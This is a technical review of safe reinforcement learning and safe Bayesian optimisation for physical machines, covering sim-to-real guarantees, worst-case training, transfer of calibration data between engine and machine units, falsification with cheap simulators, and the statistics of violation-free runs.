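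The Lab stage also produces a guarantee. The learner trains a range of policies that take different routes around obstacles. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes these variations as skills, and in the Lab the robot learns which of them work best. A statistical method called PAC-Bayes then gives a lower limit on the average success rate in new rooms. These limits were between 70% and 90%, and a limit of 70% allows up to three failures in ten runs on average.

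The guarantee assumes that the new rooms come from the same distribution as the Lab rooms. If the Lab is a simulator, the guarantee covers unfamiliar furniture layouts but not differences between real and simulated camera images. Hsu and colleagues therefore also tested the robot in ten real indoor spaces, three times in each, and describe its performance there as strong.

The shield has a similar weakness. GoSafe's backup controller acts on a measured state, whereas this shield depends on a critic network that estimates danger from an image. If the critic fails to detect a glass door, the backup policy will not intervene. Such an intermediate simulator also takes a lot of computing, according to As and colleagues, which is one reason SPiDR does without it.

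### Training for the worst case

Robust training requires a policy to meet the budget in the worst simulator instead of on average. The driving policy in the earlier example would fail because its cost on slippery floors is 8 and the budget is 5. It would fail even if the real floor had good grip, so robust training can rule out policies that would be safe on the real robot.

The loss in performance depends on how much uncertainty the engineers allow for. For example, the highest speed from which a car can stop within a fixed distance grows with the square root of the grip, so a policy that must allow for a grip of 0.3 can drive at only 61% of the speed that would be safe with a grip of 0.8. Robust training also takes more computing and is harder to set up, because the algorithm has to search for the worst conditions while it improves the policy. The worst conditions for the reward may also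 differ from the worst conditions for the cost.

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) use a simpler substitute, disturbing the robot's actions during training, since a push in the wrong direction has much the same effect as unexpected friction or mass. They first train a policy called the guide to move around safely without any task. A second policy, the student, then learns the task on the target system. As soon as the student incurs a safety penalty, the guide takes over for the rest of the run.

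They prove that for some distance δ, any guide that is safe under all physics within δ of its training simulator will be safe on the target. The proof sets δ to the largest possible difference between the simulator and the target, so the theorem means that a guide prepared for every possible target will be safe on the actual one. It does not specify how large δ is or how much disturbance is needed to produce a guide that robust. A guide that never moves the robot may also satisfy the theorem, but it would be of little use.

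They tested the guides on 64 combinations of mass and friction, between half and one and a half times the training values. The table compares guides trained without disturbance and with one level of random action noise:

| Simulated task | Budget | Worst cost, no noise | Worst cost, noise | Average cost, no noise | Average cost, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed hazard | 5 | 805 | 3.2 | 317 | 0.1 |
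| Five moving hazards | 8 | 863 | 96 | 269 | 18 |
| Eight hazards and eight vases | 25 | 537 | 859 | 89 | 168 |

Noise made the guide safe under every tested condition in the simplest task. It reduced the guide's costs in the second task but increased them in the third. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the table covers only one batch of guides.

A robust guide can still be bad at protecting a student. The guide with a worst cost of 3.2 gave exceptionally bad results when it had to do this in the worst conditions. It takes over only after something has gone wrong, and by then the robot may be in a position that the guide can't recover from. The guide from the second task did better. With a heavy robot and little friction, its student was almost completely safe from the start of training. All of these tests were simulations.

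### Limiting the worst runs

Engineers can also limit the average cost over a chosen fraction of the worst runs, a measure known as conditional value at risk. This is a middle ground between limiting the overall average and limiting the single worst case. In the earlier example, nine runs cost nothing and one costs 50, so the overall average is 5 but the average over the worst tenth is 50. A budget of 5 on the worst tenth would rule out that policy.

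*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses this kind of limit and reports a much larger hardware test than the other studies in this section. A wheeled Clearpath Jackal robot made 500 runs in a laboratory with the same layout as the simulator. Its success rate was 98.3% in simulation and 90.0% in the laboratory, but its safety rate was nearly the same in both, at 99.1% and 99.2%.

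If the safety rate counts whole runs, four of the 500 were unsafe, which puts the true rate of unsafe runs between about 0.2% and 2%. The sim-to-real gap mostly kept the robot from finishing its task, as one would hope with a cautious policy. But the real layout matched the simulated one, which removed a common source of error. The result therefore shows that the policy coped with sensor noise and delayed motors, but not that it can handle unfamiliar rooms.

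### When the simulator leaves out the low-level control

Some simulators are simple on purpose. A drone moves sideways by tilting, so a policy can learn to navigate in a model where every commanded tilt happens at once. On the full drone, a separate low-level controller has to produce the tilt, and this takes time. Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, derive how much safety this delay can cost:

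$$P(\text{safe throughout})\;\ge\;1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,\big(e_0+\beta D\big)$$

Here δ is the failure probability allowed in the simple model, and e₀ is the tilt error at the start, meaning the difference between the actual and commanded tilt. α is the share of the tilt error that remains after each step, and β is how much a change in the command adds to it. D is now the total change in commands over the run, and L is how strongly the tilt error affects the drone's next position and speed.

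The proof has three steps.

1. In the simple model, each unsafe step costs 1 without discounting, and the expected total cost is at most δ. The chance of having any unsafe step cannot be higher than the expected number of them, so it is also at most δ.
2. At each step, a wrong tilt changes the probabilities of the next position and speed by at most L times the tilt error.
3. Added up over the whole run, the tilt errors come to at most (e₀ + βD)/(1 − α).

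Suppose δ is 0.025, L is 0.1, β and D are 1, and the drone starts with the right tilt. If half of the tilt error remains after each step, the drone stays safe with a probability of at least 77.5%. If 80% of the error remains, this lower bound drops to 47.5%. If the commands change five times as much, the bound gives no guarantee in either case.

Rabiei and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated drone whose goal was exactly on the safety boundary, so any overshoot counted as a violation. They varied the low-level controller's speed of response and damping, and flew the drone from 100 starting points with each combination. Violations occurred only when the controller was both slow (5 radians per second or less) and weakly damped (a damping ratio of 0.6 or less).

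The test supports the trend the bound predicts but does not test the bound itself. L is finite only if the motion is partly random, and the simulated drone's equations include no randomness. Training also limited the average cost per time step to 0.025, whereas the theorem limits the total cost over the whole run. The theorem assumes that the simple model is exactly right whenever the tilt is right, so it does not cover wind or a wrong estimate of the drone's mass.

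Much of the protection comes from the low-level controller, which engineers can adjust without retraining the network. It has only a few settings, so they can tune it with the methods for small numbers of parameters. Rabiei and colleagues also suggest training the policy with a smaller δ to make up for the safety lost to imperfect tracking. Limiting how quickly the policy can change its commands would also reduce D, but it would make the drone slower to avoid an obstacle.

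## Carrying data from one unit to the next in serial production

After tuning the low-level controller of one drone, engineers have to do the same for every other drone of that design. The units differ because parts vary within their tolerances, motors wear, and customers fly in different weather. But they share a design, and when the hundredth unit reaches the test bench, the factory already has data from the first 99.

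Calibration takes enough time and money to make data from earlier units worth using. Versmissen, Vlaswinkel and Willems (2026) write that the time and cost of calibrating an engine rise sharply when engineers map its complete operating range, and that the engine must stay safe and stable throughout. König and colleagues adapted the controller of a motion system for semiconductor production, where even a single run with excessive vibration is unacceptable.

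Calibrating many units also requires a lower risk per trial. If a factory calibrates 1,000 units with 10 trials each, and each trial has the 2.3% risk of a safety violation that a confidence factor of 2 allows, it should expect about 230 violations. A factor of 3 would reduce that to about 14, provided the model's probabilities are still accurate that far from its prediction.

### What an earlier unit can reveal

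Records from an earlier unit include effects missing from a simulator, such as the brake delay in the example above. But the records contain few or no failures, because engineers kept that unit within its safety limits.

How much one unit's data reveal about the next depends on how much units differ. Suppose that engines of one design have a temperature limit of 900 degrees, and that their temperatures at any given setting vary around the design's average with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. If engineers have measured n earlier engines precisely and know nothing else about the design, their prediction for the next engine has a standard deviation of

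$$5\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

The 1 stands for the new engine's own deviation from the average, and 1/n for the error in estimating that average from n engines. Engineers also have to estimate the 5 degrees from the same engines, with a typical relative error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)).

| Earlier engines | Uncertainty for the next engine | Margin below the limit, factor of 2 | Typical error in the estimated spread |
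|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1° | 14.1° | no estimate possible |
| 2 | 6.1° | 12.2° | 71% |
| 10 | 5.2° | 10.5° | 24% |
| 30 | 5.1° | 10.2° | 13% |

After the first few engines, more data hardly narrow the margin, but they let engineers estimate how wide it needs to be. With data from only one earlier engine, engineers have to guess how much engines vary. Copying that engine's best setting without a margin is risky. If it ran at 895 degrees at that setting, the next engine has a 24% chance of exceeding 900.

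Pooling the records of many units can hide this risk. If the design's average at some setting is exactly 900 degrees, half of all engines would overheat there. Only the cooler half could have produced safe records at that setting, and those records would average 896 degrees with no violations. A model that gives each unit its own deviation from the design's average reduces this bias, because the same units' records at milder settings show that they run cool.

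The best way to shrink the margin is to measure the new unit. With ten earlier engines and a temperature sensor whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, one trial at a mild setting cuts the required margin from 10.5 degrees to 3.7. The smaller margin applies at all settings only if the new engine deviates by the same amount everywhere. But an injector that delivers 3% too much fuel would add only about a fifth as much extra heat at a fifth of full load as at full load, and sensor noise might hide the difference. An autoregressive model can represent such a deviation with its scale factor, but a learner that has only run the engine gently has little data for estimating that factor.

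Units can also differ in their sensors. *Bayesian calibration of engine-out NOx models for engine-to-engine transferability* (2026) presents a method for predicting nitrogen oxide emissions, where models built on a small number of engines can be insufficient. The method starts from a model of a nominal engine, infers each engine's sensor biases, and corrects the predictions without retraining the model. This addresses a weakness of the joint models described earlier, which handle a shifted output much better than a shifted input. However, it only improves predictions and does not choose which trials to run.

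### One prototype under two conditions

Li and colleagues tested safe transfer on two sets of engine data. In one, the source and target data came from the same prototype engine under different conditions, which resembles recalibrating a unit after its surroundings have changed. The learner varied the speed and air charge and modelled the engine's roughness (how unevenly it runs). The learner had to keep the temperature below a limit that about 53% of the settings met. It started with 500 source points and 20 target points, then ran 100 trials.

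The joint models reached a lower error and covered more of the safe area with fewer trials than the learner without source data. By the end, that learner had also covered the whole safe area, so Li and colleagues suspect that the engine had no clearly separate safe regions under these conditions. No learner ran an unsafe trial, and almost every setting that the models rated as safe was safe.

Li and colleagues' test was probably easier than learning on a real engine. They replaced the engine with a coregionalisation model fitted to both data sets, so the source and target were related in the way such a model assumes. The model's predictions were also smoother than the engine's behaviour. On held-out data, its errors were about 0.45 for roughness and 0.25 for temperature on a normalised scale, so it missed roughly a fifth of the variation in roughness and 6% of the variation in temperature.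 A learner on the real engine would have to cope with those irregularities near the limit.

### Two related engines

The other test used records from two related engines and is closer to carrying data from one unit to the next. The learner modelled unburnt hydrocarbons in the exhaust while keeping the temperature within limits that about 65% of the target engine's records met. The learner used 13 inputs, including past values, and again started with 500 source points. The 20 initial target points all came from low speed and low load, much as an engineer might start a new engine gently. In each of the 200 rounds, the learner chose from 10,000 randomly drawn records.

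The hierarchical model mapped the safe area in fewer trials than the learner without source data but did not predict emissions any better. The hierarchical models did not wrongly rate a larger share of settings as safe. The flexible coregionalisation model was overconfident about safety at first and took longer to become reliable. Its prediction error and false safe ratings settled only after 100 trials, when Li and colleagues had refitted it for the second time.

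That early overconfidence shows in the number of unsafe trials. The coregionalisation model averaged 18 in a run of 200 trials, compared with 9 for the learner without source data and 11 to 13 for the hierarchical models. The hierarchical models ran slightly more unsafe trials than the learner without source data, even though they did not wrongly rate more of the space as safe. This is possible because the learning algorithm favours the edge of the safe set, where wrong ratings are most common.

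No engine was at risk in either test. In the two-engine test, every "unsafe trial" was a recorded temperature that the engine had already reached, past a limit that the researchers chose for the benchmark. Replaying records is also easier than repeating them on a test bench. Each record includes the engine's recent past, so the learner would have to drive the engine through the same sequence of speeds and loads, keeping every step safe.

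The two engines may also differ more than consecutive units from a production line would, as their records did not have the same inputs. Transfer between two units of the same model should be easier, but the test cannot show how much easier.

### Learning from many earlier tasks

With data from dozens of units, a factory can learn how units typically vary and build that into the model before the next unit arrives. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022) describe a way to do this in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*. They learn the Gaussian process's prior, meaning its default prediction and its kernel, from many earlier tasks, which can be other units or the same machine doing different jobs.

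1. Pick a kernel variance and a length-scale. Fit the model to the first few measurements of an earlier task and predict the remaining ones. Repeat this for every task and every possible number of starting measurements.
2. Check the error bars at 20 confidence levels between 80% and 100%. A 90% interval, for example, has to contain at least 90% of the measurements that the model had not seen.
3. Among the parameter pairs that pass every check, choose the one with the smallest average uncertainty.
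4. Train neural networks to supply a more informative default prediction and kernel, with the model from step 3 as a fallback where data are scarce.
5. Run SafeOpt or a similar algorithm on the new task with this prior.

Steps 1 and 2 directly test for the danger of an overlong length-scale. They are slow because each parameter pair requires many model fits, but most pairs can be skipped. Raising the variance or shortening the length-scale almost always makes the error bars wider. If a pair fails the checks, every pair with a smaller variance and a longer length-scale will fail too. If a pair passes, the search can ignore pairs with even wider error bars. For a guaranteed precision of one sixteenth of the search range, this takes at most 81 tests, while a full grid takes 289. On a simulated machine, the search came very close to the best safe pair after 20 tests.

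The training in step 4 comes from Rothfuss, Heyn and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space*, who developed it because existing methods of this kind often produced overconfident uncertainties. It penalises the networks for departing from the fallback model, with a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{1}{nT}$$

for n earlier tasks with T measurements each. With 20 tasks of 400 measurements, the weight is 0.22. With one task it is about 1, so the networks have much less freedom when there is little to learn from.

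The main test used a linear motion system for inspecting semiconductor wafers. The learner tuned three controller gains to reduce the position error. The safety limit applied to the highest frequency in the error signal, a sign of damaging vibration. The earlier tasks were 20 movements between 10 micrometres and 10 millimetres long, with 400 measurements each. Like records from a production line, their data came from safe tuning runs and contained only safe measurements.

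In simulation and on the real machine, the learned prior led to good gains much faster than an ordinary one, and no run broke the limit. The comparison learners, which used the parameters from step 3 without the neural networks, also stayed within the limit. The careful choice of kernel parameters was therefore enough for safety in these tests, and the learned prior mainly added speed.

This is the strongest hardware result so far for learning from many earlier tasks under a safety limit, but all the tasks ran on one type of machine and differed only in the length of the movement. The test did not include a second unit with its own friction and wear. The method also needs a lot of earlier data, here 8,000 measurements, which is realistic for a factory that stores its calibration data but not for the first few units of a new product.

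### Why a single source was not enough

When Li and colleagues gave this method only one source engine, almost a quarter of its trials were unsafe. The table of engine temperatures helps to explain why, since data from one engine can't show how much engines differ. The prior that best fits such data has a default prediction that matches that engine's measurements, with almost no uncertainty. The penalty in step 4 counteracts this, but the fallback model also gets its parameters from the same engine.

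Li and colleagues suggest that the lack of several sources is one reason the method rarely found a second safe region. It probably also explains many of the unsafe trials. The fixed parameters are another likely cause, because a prior that starts out overconfident stays overconfident for the whole run.

For the second or third unit of a series, a hierarchical model with a cautious residual is a better choice than a learned prior, which makes more sense once there are data from a few dozen units. Even then, the prior covers only the kinds of variation that those units showed. If the factory changes its turbocharger supplier after unit 30, the next engine may behave unlike any in the records. Rothfuss and colleagues warn that their method may be unsafe when it has too little data or when the new task differs systematically from the earlier ones.

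### Production machines and pilot plants

Other work on production equipment uses transfer to reduce the number of trials but does not learn a safety limit. In *Sample-Efficient Bayesian Transfer Learning for Online Machine Parameter Optimization*, Wagner, Nagel and colleagues (2025) tuned laser cutting machines with data from 30 earlier tasks. Each trial requires cutting a part and checking its quality, so a failed trial wastes material and machine time. They tested their method on statistical models of the cutting process and then on a real machine, with one run for each method compared.

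The only restriction on the trials was a fixed range for each parameter, which cannot rule out bad combinations. For example, a high cutting speed and a low laser power may each be acceptable alone but fail to cut through the metal together. On the real machine, some of the competing methods caused interrupted cuts. Each method was run only once, so this may have been bad luck, but it shows that a learned limit would be useful even where nobody is in danger.

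*Combined Task Bayesian Optimization* (Yoshizaki and Kano, 2017) carried data from a pilot plant to a commercial one. Both plants made the same pharmaceutical granules, but with equipment of different sizes. Pilot plants often have different sensors and inputs as well, so the method converts pilot settings into commercial ones by multiplying them by a matrix estimated along with the rest of the model. A factor between −1 and 1 then scales the kernel between pilot and commercial measurements, as a task correlation would.

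The goal was to bring the product's quality as close as possible to a target. The company supplied 40 samples from the pilot plant. Since the researchers could not run many experiments at the commercial plant, they replaced it with a neural network fitted to its data and repeated each test 100 times. The table gives the median distance from the target. The last column is calculated assuming that the runs are independent and normally distributed.

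| Commercial trials | Without pilot data | With pilot data | Chance that a run with pilot data does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.28 | 1.97 | 64% |
| 5 | 1.74 | 1.61 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 60% |

The pilot data helped about as much as one or two additional commercial trials. That may be worthwhile on expensive equipment, but a company that scales up only one product could easily see no benefit. The network that stood in for the commercial plant was also rough, since a network of that size normally has 83 adjustable weights and only 32 samples from the plant were available. The search had no safety constraint, so the results are not evidence about the risk of the trials.

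### Evidence from real units

The studies cover different parts of the serial-production case:

| Study | Source of the earlier data | Where the new trials took place | Learned safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, one prototype | The same engine under other conditions | A statistical model of the engine | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, two engines | A related engine | Recorded data | Yes |
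| Rothfuss and colleagues | Other movements of the motion system | A simulation and the real machine | Yes |
| Wagner and colleagues | 30 earlier cutting tasks | Statistical models and a real machine | No |
| Yoshizaki and Kano | A pilot plant | A neural network model of the plant | No |

None of them used data from one physical unit to keep trials safe on another unit of the same design. No report from a production line or test bench in 2025 or 2026 appears to describe this either. The closest hardware example is probably in the review by Stenger and colleagues, where predictions learned on one robot helped tune a slightly different one.

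Safe transfer between units of a series is still a proposal, but a plausible one. Li and colleagues list serial production among the applications of their method. Yoshizaki and Kano suggest using theirs to carry data from a "mother plant" to a copy, which has the same equipment but different best settings. A copy should be an easier target than a plant of another size because its inputs already match those of the mother plant, so no conversion matrix is needed.

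## Testing the method before and during real trials

Engineers have no published example of carrying safe learning from one unit to the next, so whoever approves their first run has to rely on other evidence. The approver should first determine how much harm a violation would do. Fiedler and colleagues contrast a crash that could destroy a robot with one that only spoils an experiment. In the second case, a few crashes may be acceptable if they make learning faster. SafeOpt and related algorithms are for the first case, where the whole run should pass without a violation.

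### What to measure

Four numbers describe how safe and how useful a run was.

| Measure | Definition | Where engineers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Trials that broke a limit, divided by all trials | On the real machine or in a benchmark |
| Severity | Sum of the amounts by which trials fell below the threshold | On the real machine or in a benchmark |
| Unsafe settings marked safe | Share of candidate settings that are in the safe set but unsafe | Only in a benchmark |
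| Safe settings missed | Share of candidate settings that are safe but outside the safe set | Only in a benchmark |

The first definition comes from *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* and the second from *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024). For the other two, Li and colleagues count points in the candidate list, but they report the safe settings found, not those missed.

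Any of these numbers can mislead on its own. A learner that never leaves its initial safe set scores perfectly on the first three but learns almost nothing. With a limit of 900 degrees, ten trials at 901 have the same total severity as one trial at 910, but the trial at 910 may do more damage, so an approver should also ask for the worst violation. A small share of wrong ratings does not guarantee few violations, as the two-engine test showed.

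The last two measures require knowing the true safe set, so engineers have to compute them in a simulated trial before the real one. One simulator can serve as the source, while an altered version stands in for the real machine. The alterations should include effects that the source may lack, such as a delay in the brakes. If the two simulators are identical, the trial will not test how the method handles the sim-to-real gap.

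### Why a limit per trial is not a limit per run

If each of N trials carries an independent risk p of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in the run is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

The next table applies this to 200 trials, the number in each of Li and colleagues' runs on the engine records. It assumes that there is one safety function, that the model is correct and that every trial is on the edge of the safe set.

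| Confidence factor | Risk per trial | Chance of at least one violation in 200 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 99% |
| 2.5 | 0.62% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 24% |
| 3.5 | 0.023% | 5% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.6% |

To keep the chance of any violation in 200 trials under 5%, each trial may carry a risk of only about 0.025%, which requires a factor of about 3.5. This holds even if the trials are not independent, because the chance of at least one violation is at most the sum of the individual risks, and 200 times 0.025% is 5%.

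The larger factor makes source data less useful. In the earlier example with a task correlation of 0.8, the method accepts settings with a simulator reading of at least 1.50 when the factor is 2, but requires at least 2.63 when the factor is 3.5. The share of settings it can certify from simulator data alone falls from about 7% to 0.4%. A team that proposes a factor of 2 for a long run should have to explain why most of its trials will stay well inside the edge of the safe region.

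The chance that a whole run stays safe can be well below the per-trial figure, as an experiment by Fiedler and colleagues shows. They generated a random function and ran SafeOpt on it 10,000 times, each time from a random safe start. With a constant factor of 2, 2,862 runs had at least one violation. With the mathematically valid factor and an accepted failure probability of 1%, none did. But that factor depends on the limit B, which is hard to derive. When they set B to a quarter of its true value, 1,338 runs had at least one violation.

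They also tested the error bars on 100 functions, with 10,000 random data sets for each. With a factor of 2, the true function left the error band somewhere in 27% of the data sets on average. The standard deviation between functions was 39 percentage points, so the band must have failed very often for some functions and rarely for others. A team that rehearses on one simulated target may have picked an easy one, so the approver should ask for results on many.

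### What a clean record proves

Suppose a learner completes N independent trials, all with the same risk, without a violation. The highest risk that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

After 200 trials without a violation, the 95% upper bound on the risk per trial is about 1.5%. If the risk were that high, the next 200 trials would have a 95% chance of at least one violation. Showing with the same confidence that the risk is below 0.025% would take about 12,000 trials without a violation, far more than anyone will run on an engine.

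Counting whole runs rather than individual trials is often better, because trials in one run share a model, and one length-scale that is too long can make many of them unsafe. If 59 independent runs pass without a violation, the risk per run is below 5% at 95% confidence, however the risk varies between trials within a run. Doing 59 runs is easy in simulation but rarely possible on hardware.

A clean record also applies only to the conditions that produced it. If the learner spent 190 of its 200 trials deep inside the first safe region, the record provides little evidence about the edge and none about a separate region. The record has to start over with a new source or joint model.

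### Searching for failures in cheap simulators

Falsification searches for conditions in which a finished controller breaks a safety requirement, whereas random testing spends most of its time on conditions that cause no trouble. *Falsification of Learning-Based Controllers through Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization* (Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri, 2022) uses simulators at several levels of fidelity for this search.

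1. Engineers write the requirement as a number that is positive when the controller meets it and negative when it fails. They also list the uncertain conditions, such as the mass of a pole and its starting angle.
2. The method runs a few tests in each simulator and links the results with the autoregressive model.
3. It picks the condition and the simulator that promise the most information about the worst case per unit of cost.
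4. It runs that test, updates the model and returns to step 3.

Marco and colleagues used the same rule for tuning, but here the search looks for the worst result instead of the best. The first study tested controllers for three simulated tasks: a cart-pole, a car climbing a hill and a lunar lander. The low-fidelity simulator was the high-fidelity one with either noisy sensors or states rounded to two decimal places. The search found about as many failures as one that used only the high-fidelity simulator, with 10% to 24% fewer high-fidelity tests. The researchers assumed that a high-fidelity test takes five times the resources of a low-fidelity one, so for the same total number of tests, the search saves about 8% to 19% of the resources.

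In the follow-up, *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024) based the cost ratios on measured running times and on how closely the simulators' outputs matched. They also reran failures from the cheaper simulators in the most expensive one and counted only those that occurred there too. The table shows how much less each confirmed failure cost than in a search that used only the most expensive simulator.

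| Simulated task | Saving with two simulators | Saving with three simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 32% | 50% |
| Lunar lander | 65% | 69% |
| Highway driving | 26% | 18% |
| Merging into traffic | 58% | 3% |
| Roundabout | 70% | 61% |

With three simulators, the search ran half of its merging tests on the one that needed the most computation, compared with 8% when it had two simulators. The paper's text gives these two figures in the opposite order, probably by mistake.

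A search can use fewer resources per failure found and still be less thorough. Within 200 tests, the search that used only the most resource-intensive simulator found more failures in four of the five tasks. An approver concerned about undiscovered failures should ask how many failures the search found in total and whether the saved resources were used to run more tests.

### How much a simulated pass is worth

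*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often cheap simulators miss failures by running 592 driving scenarios in both cheap and expensive simulators. The cheap ones caught at most about a quarter of the failures that the expensive ones found. SimFusion therefore trains a classifier on these paired results to predict whether the two simulators will agree. It uses the cheap simulator for a new scenario only if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8. The table shows how many failures the expensive simulator confirmed per search, averaged over six searches for each method.

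| Driving scenario | Cheap simulator only | Expensive simulator only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cutting in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Changing lanes on a highway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

SimFusion also ran 31% fewer tests in the slow simulator than a search that used only that simulator. But when Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the fast simulator, 20% of the braking scenarios and 16% of the highway scenarios failed in the slow one. A team that screens with a fast simulator should also rerun a sample of the passing scenarios in the slow one and report how many fail.

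The expensive simulator can also miss failures. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for changes to the camera image that would drive a small camera-guided rover off its track. The researchers replayed 60 of these changes twice each in the simulator and compared the results with those from the real rover.

| | Real rover left the track | Real rover stayed on the track |
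|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on the track | 28 | 31 |

Nearly all the simulated failures also happened on the real rover, but 47% of the simulated passes were failures there. That figure is high partly because the researchers chose image changes likely to cause trouble, and the real track had tighter turns than the simulated one. Even so, approvers can reject a controller because of a simulated failure, but they should treat a simulated pass only as a reason to go on to the next test.

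A search can't find a failure that is missing from all its simulators. In the earlier braking example, no simulator includes the delay in the real brakes, so even a search over every grip value would find only stopping distances that are too short, and running more tests would only make engineers more confident in them.

Using several simulators helps if their errors differ. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents a method that looks for failures that occur in more than one simulator. This saves developers from investigating failures caused by a simulator's own errors, but it is the wrong way to screen failures when deciding whether to approve a driving system. If only one simulator models the brake delay, a failure that appears only there may also happen on the real car.

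According to *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), researchers rarely measure whether a program that passes in simulation also passes on the robot. Teams can partly address this by testing in stages. *Software Engineering for Self-Adaptive Robotics* (2025) describes a common sequence that starts with a simulated model, then moves to the integrated software, and then adds real hardware. The last stage could reveal the brake delay if it includes the real brakes.

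### Rules on simulation evidence

Regulators accept simulation as evidence in some fields. The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, lets manufacturers use simulated tests if they show that their simulation tools are credible for that purpose. In interviews for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, engineers repeatedly raised the sim-to-real gap. According to the study, a simulator may be adequate for testing how a car plans its route but unsuitable for testing its sensors or the timing of its hardware. A simulator's suitability for safe learning similarly depends on how well it predicts the safety value near the limit.

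Standards for machine controls set a much stricter target than any learned safe set could meet. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by how often they may fail dangerously. Level d, which is common for protective stops on industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about three million hours without a failure, so engineers rely on analysing the design and its components. ISO 13849-1 wasn't written for a machine that experiments on itself, but it suggests a sensible division of work in which the learner can decide which trials are worth running, while a separate safety function stops the machine.

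### Stops and limits that work without the source

A backup controller or an emergency stop protects the machine even if the source is badly wrong, as long as it acts in time. GoSafe's backup kept the real pole up through several complete runs, and the cart-pole learner also relied on a backup. But if engineers tune the backup in the same simulator as the learner, it may share the learner's errors. They should measure its response time on the real machine and test it from the worst states the learner could reach. In simulated tests by Zubia and colleagues, a guide policy that was safe on its own failed to rescue a student policy that had already reached a dangerous state.

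The approver should ask how often the emergency stop intervened. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (2025) describes a safety layer that halts a robot when its speed would lead to a collision, and counts these stops as failed tests. A run with 40 emergency stops and no violations shows that the stop worked, but also that the learner's safe set was wrong.

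Hard limits check each trial after the learner has picked it. LoSBO's rule is stronger than a fixed range for each input. A setting at distance d from a past trial with a safety reading z is allowed only if

$$z-E-L\,d\ge T$$

where E is the largest possible measurement error, L is the steepest possible slope and T is the threshold. If E and L are right, Fiedler and colleagues prove that no trial can be unsafe, whatever the statistical model predicts. They warn against estimating L from trials on the target, because those trials would already have to be safe. If L comes from a simulator, engineers should add a margin.

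Taking small steps at first leaves time to correct the model. The best evidence comes from the simulated fuel system, where Schillinger and colleagues had far fewer unsafe measurements when they capped the length-scale early on, though their method also refitted the kernel during the run. A limit on step size also rules out jumps to a separate safe region. Such a jump should need its own approval.

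### When to stop trusting the source

Every real trial can test the model if the learner records its prediction first. The lower end of the predicted range should be μ − 2√(σ² + σₙ²), which includes the measurement noise. If the model is right, about 2.3% of readings fall below that line, and the chance of three or more low readings in 20 trials is about 1%. Three low readings in 20 trials are therefore a reasonable signal to stop, even if none of them broke the limit.

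This check is useful, but it may take many trials to reveal a problem. If the true errors are twice as large as the model assumes, 16% of readings fall below the line, and 20 trials produce three or more low readings only 64% of the time. Engineers can improve the odds of catching the problem by also checking the model's predictions against real measurements set aside from before the run. Rothfuss and colleagues ran a thorough version of this check on earlier tasks, and none of their runs on the real motion system broke the limit.

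A learner can also adjust its caution automatically. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* introduced a method that keeps the violation rate below a chosen level without assuming anything about the shape of the safety function. It still needs at least one setting that is known to be safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) writes the update as

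$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t+\eta\,(e_t-\alpha)$$

Here e_t is 1 if trial t broke the limit and 0 otherwise, α is the target violation rate, and η sets how fast Δ changes. The confidence factor rises with Δ. With α at 5%, one violation raises Δ by 0.95η and each clean trial lowers it by 0.05η, so 19 clean trials cancel one violation.

The method learns from violations, so it has to allow some. This makes it better suited to a robot that can survive a few falls than to an engine that can't survive overheating. Applying the rule to a warning limit, such as 880 degrees on an engine that must stay below 900, would let the learner become more careful after harmless warnings. The guarantee would cover only the rate of warnings, but the engine would still be 20 degrees below the 900-degree limit when the first one came.

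Before the run, the team should write down how it will respond if one of these signals appears. If the factor is 3.5, a single violation is enough reason to stop, because at most about 5% of such runs would have any violations if the model were correct. The machine should then return to its initial safe set, and the learner should refit its model without the source. It can keep all the real measurements but should drop every setting that was certified only on the basis of the source.
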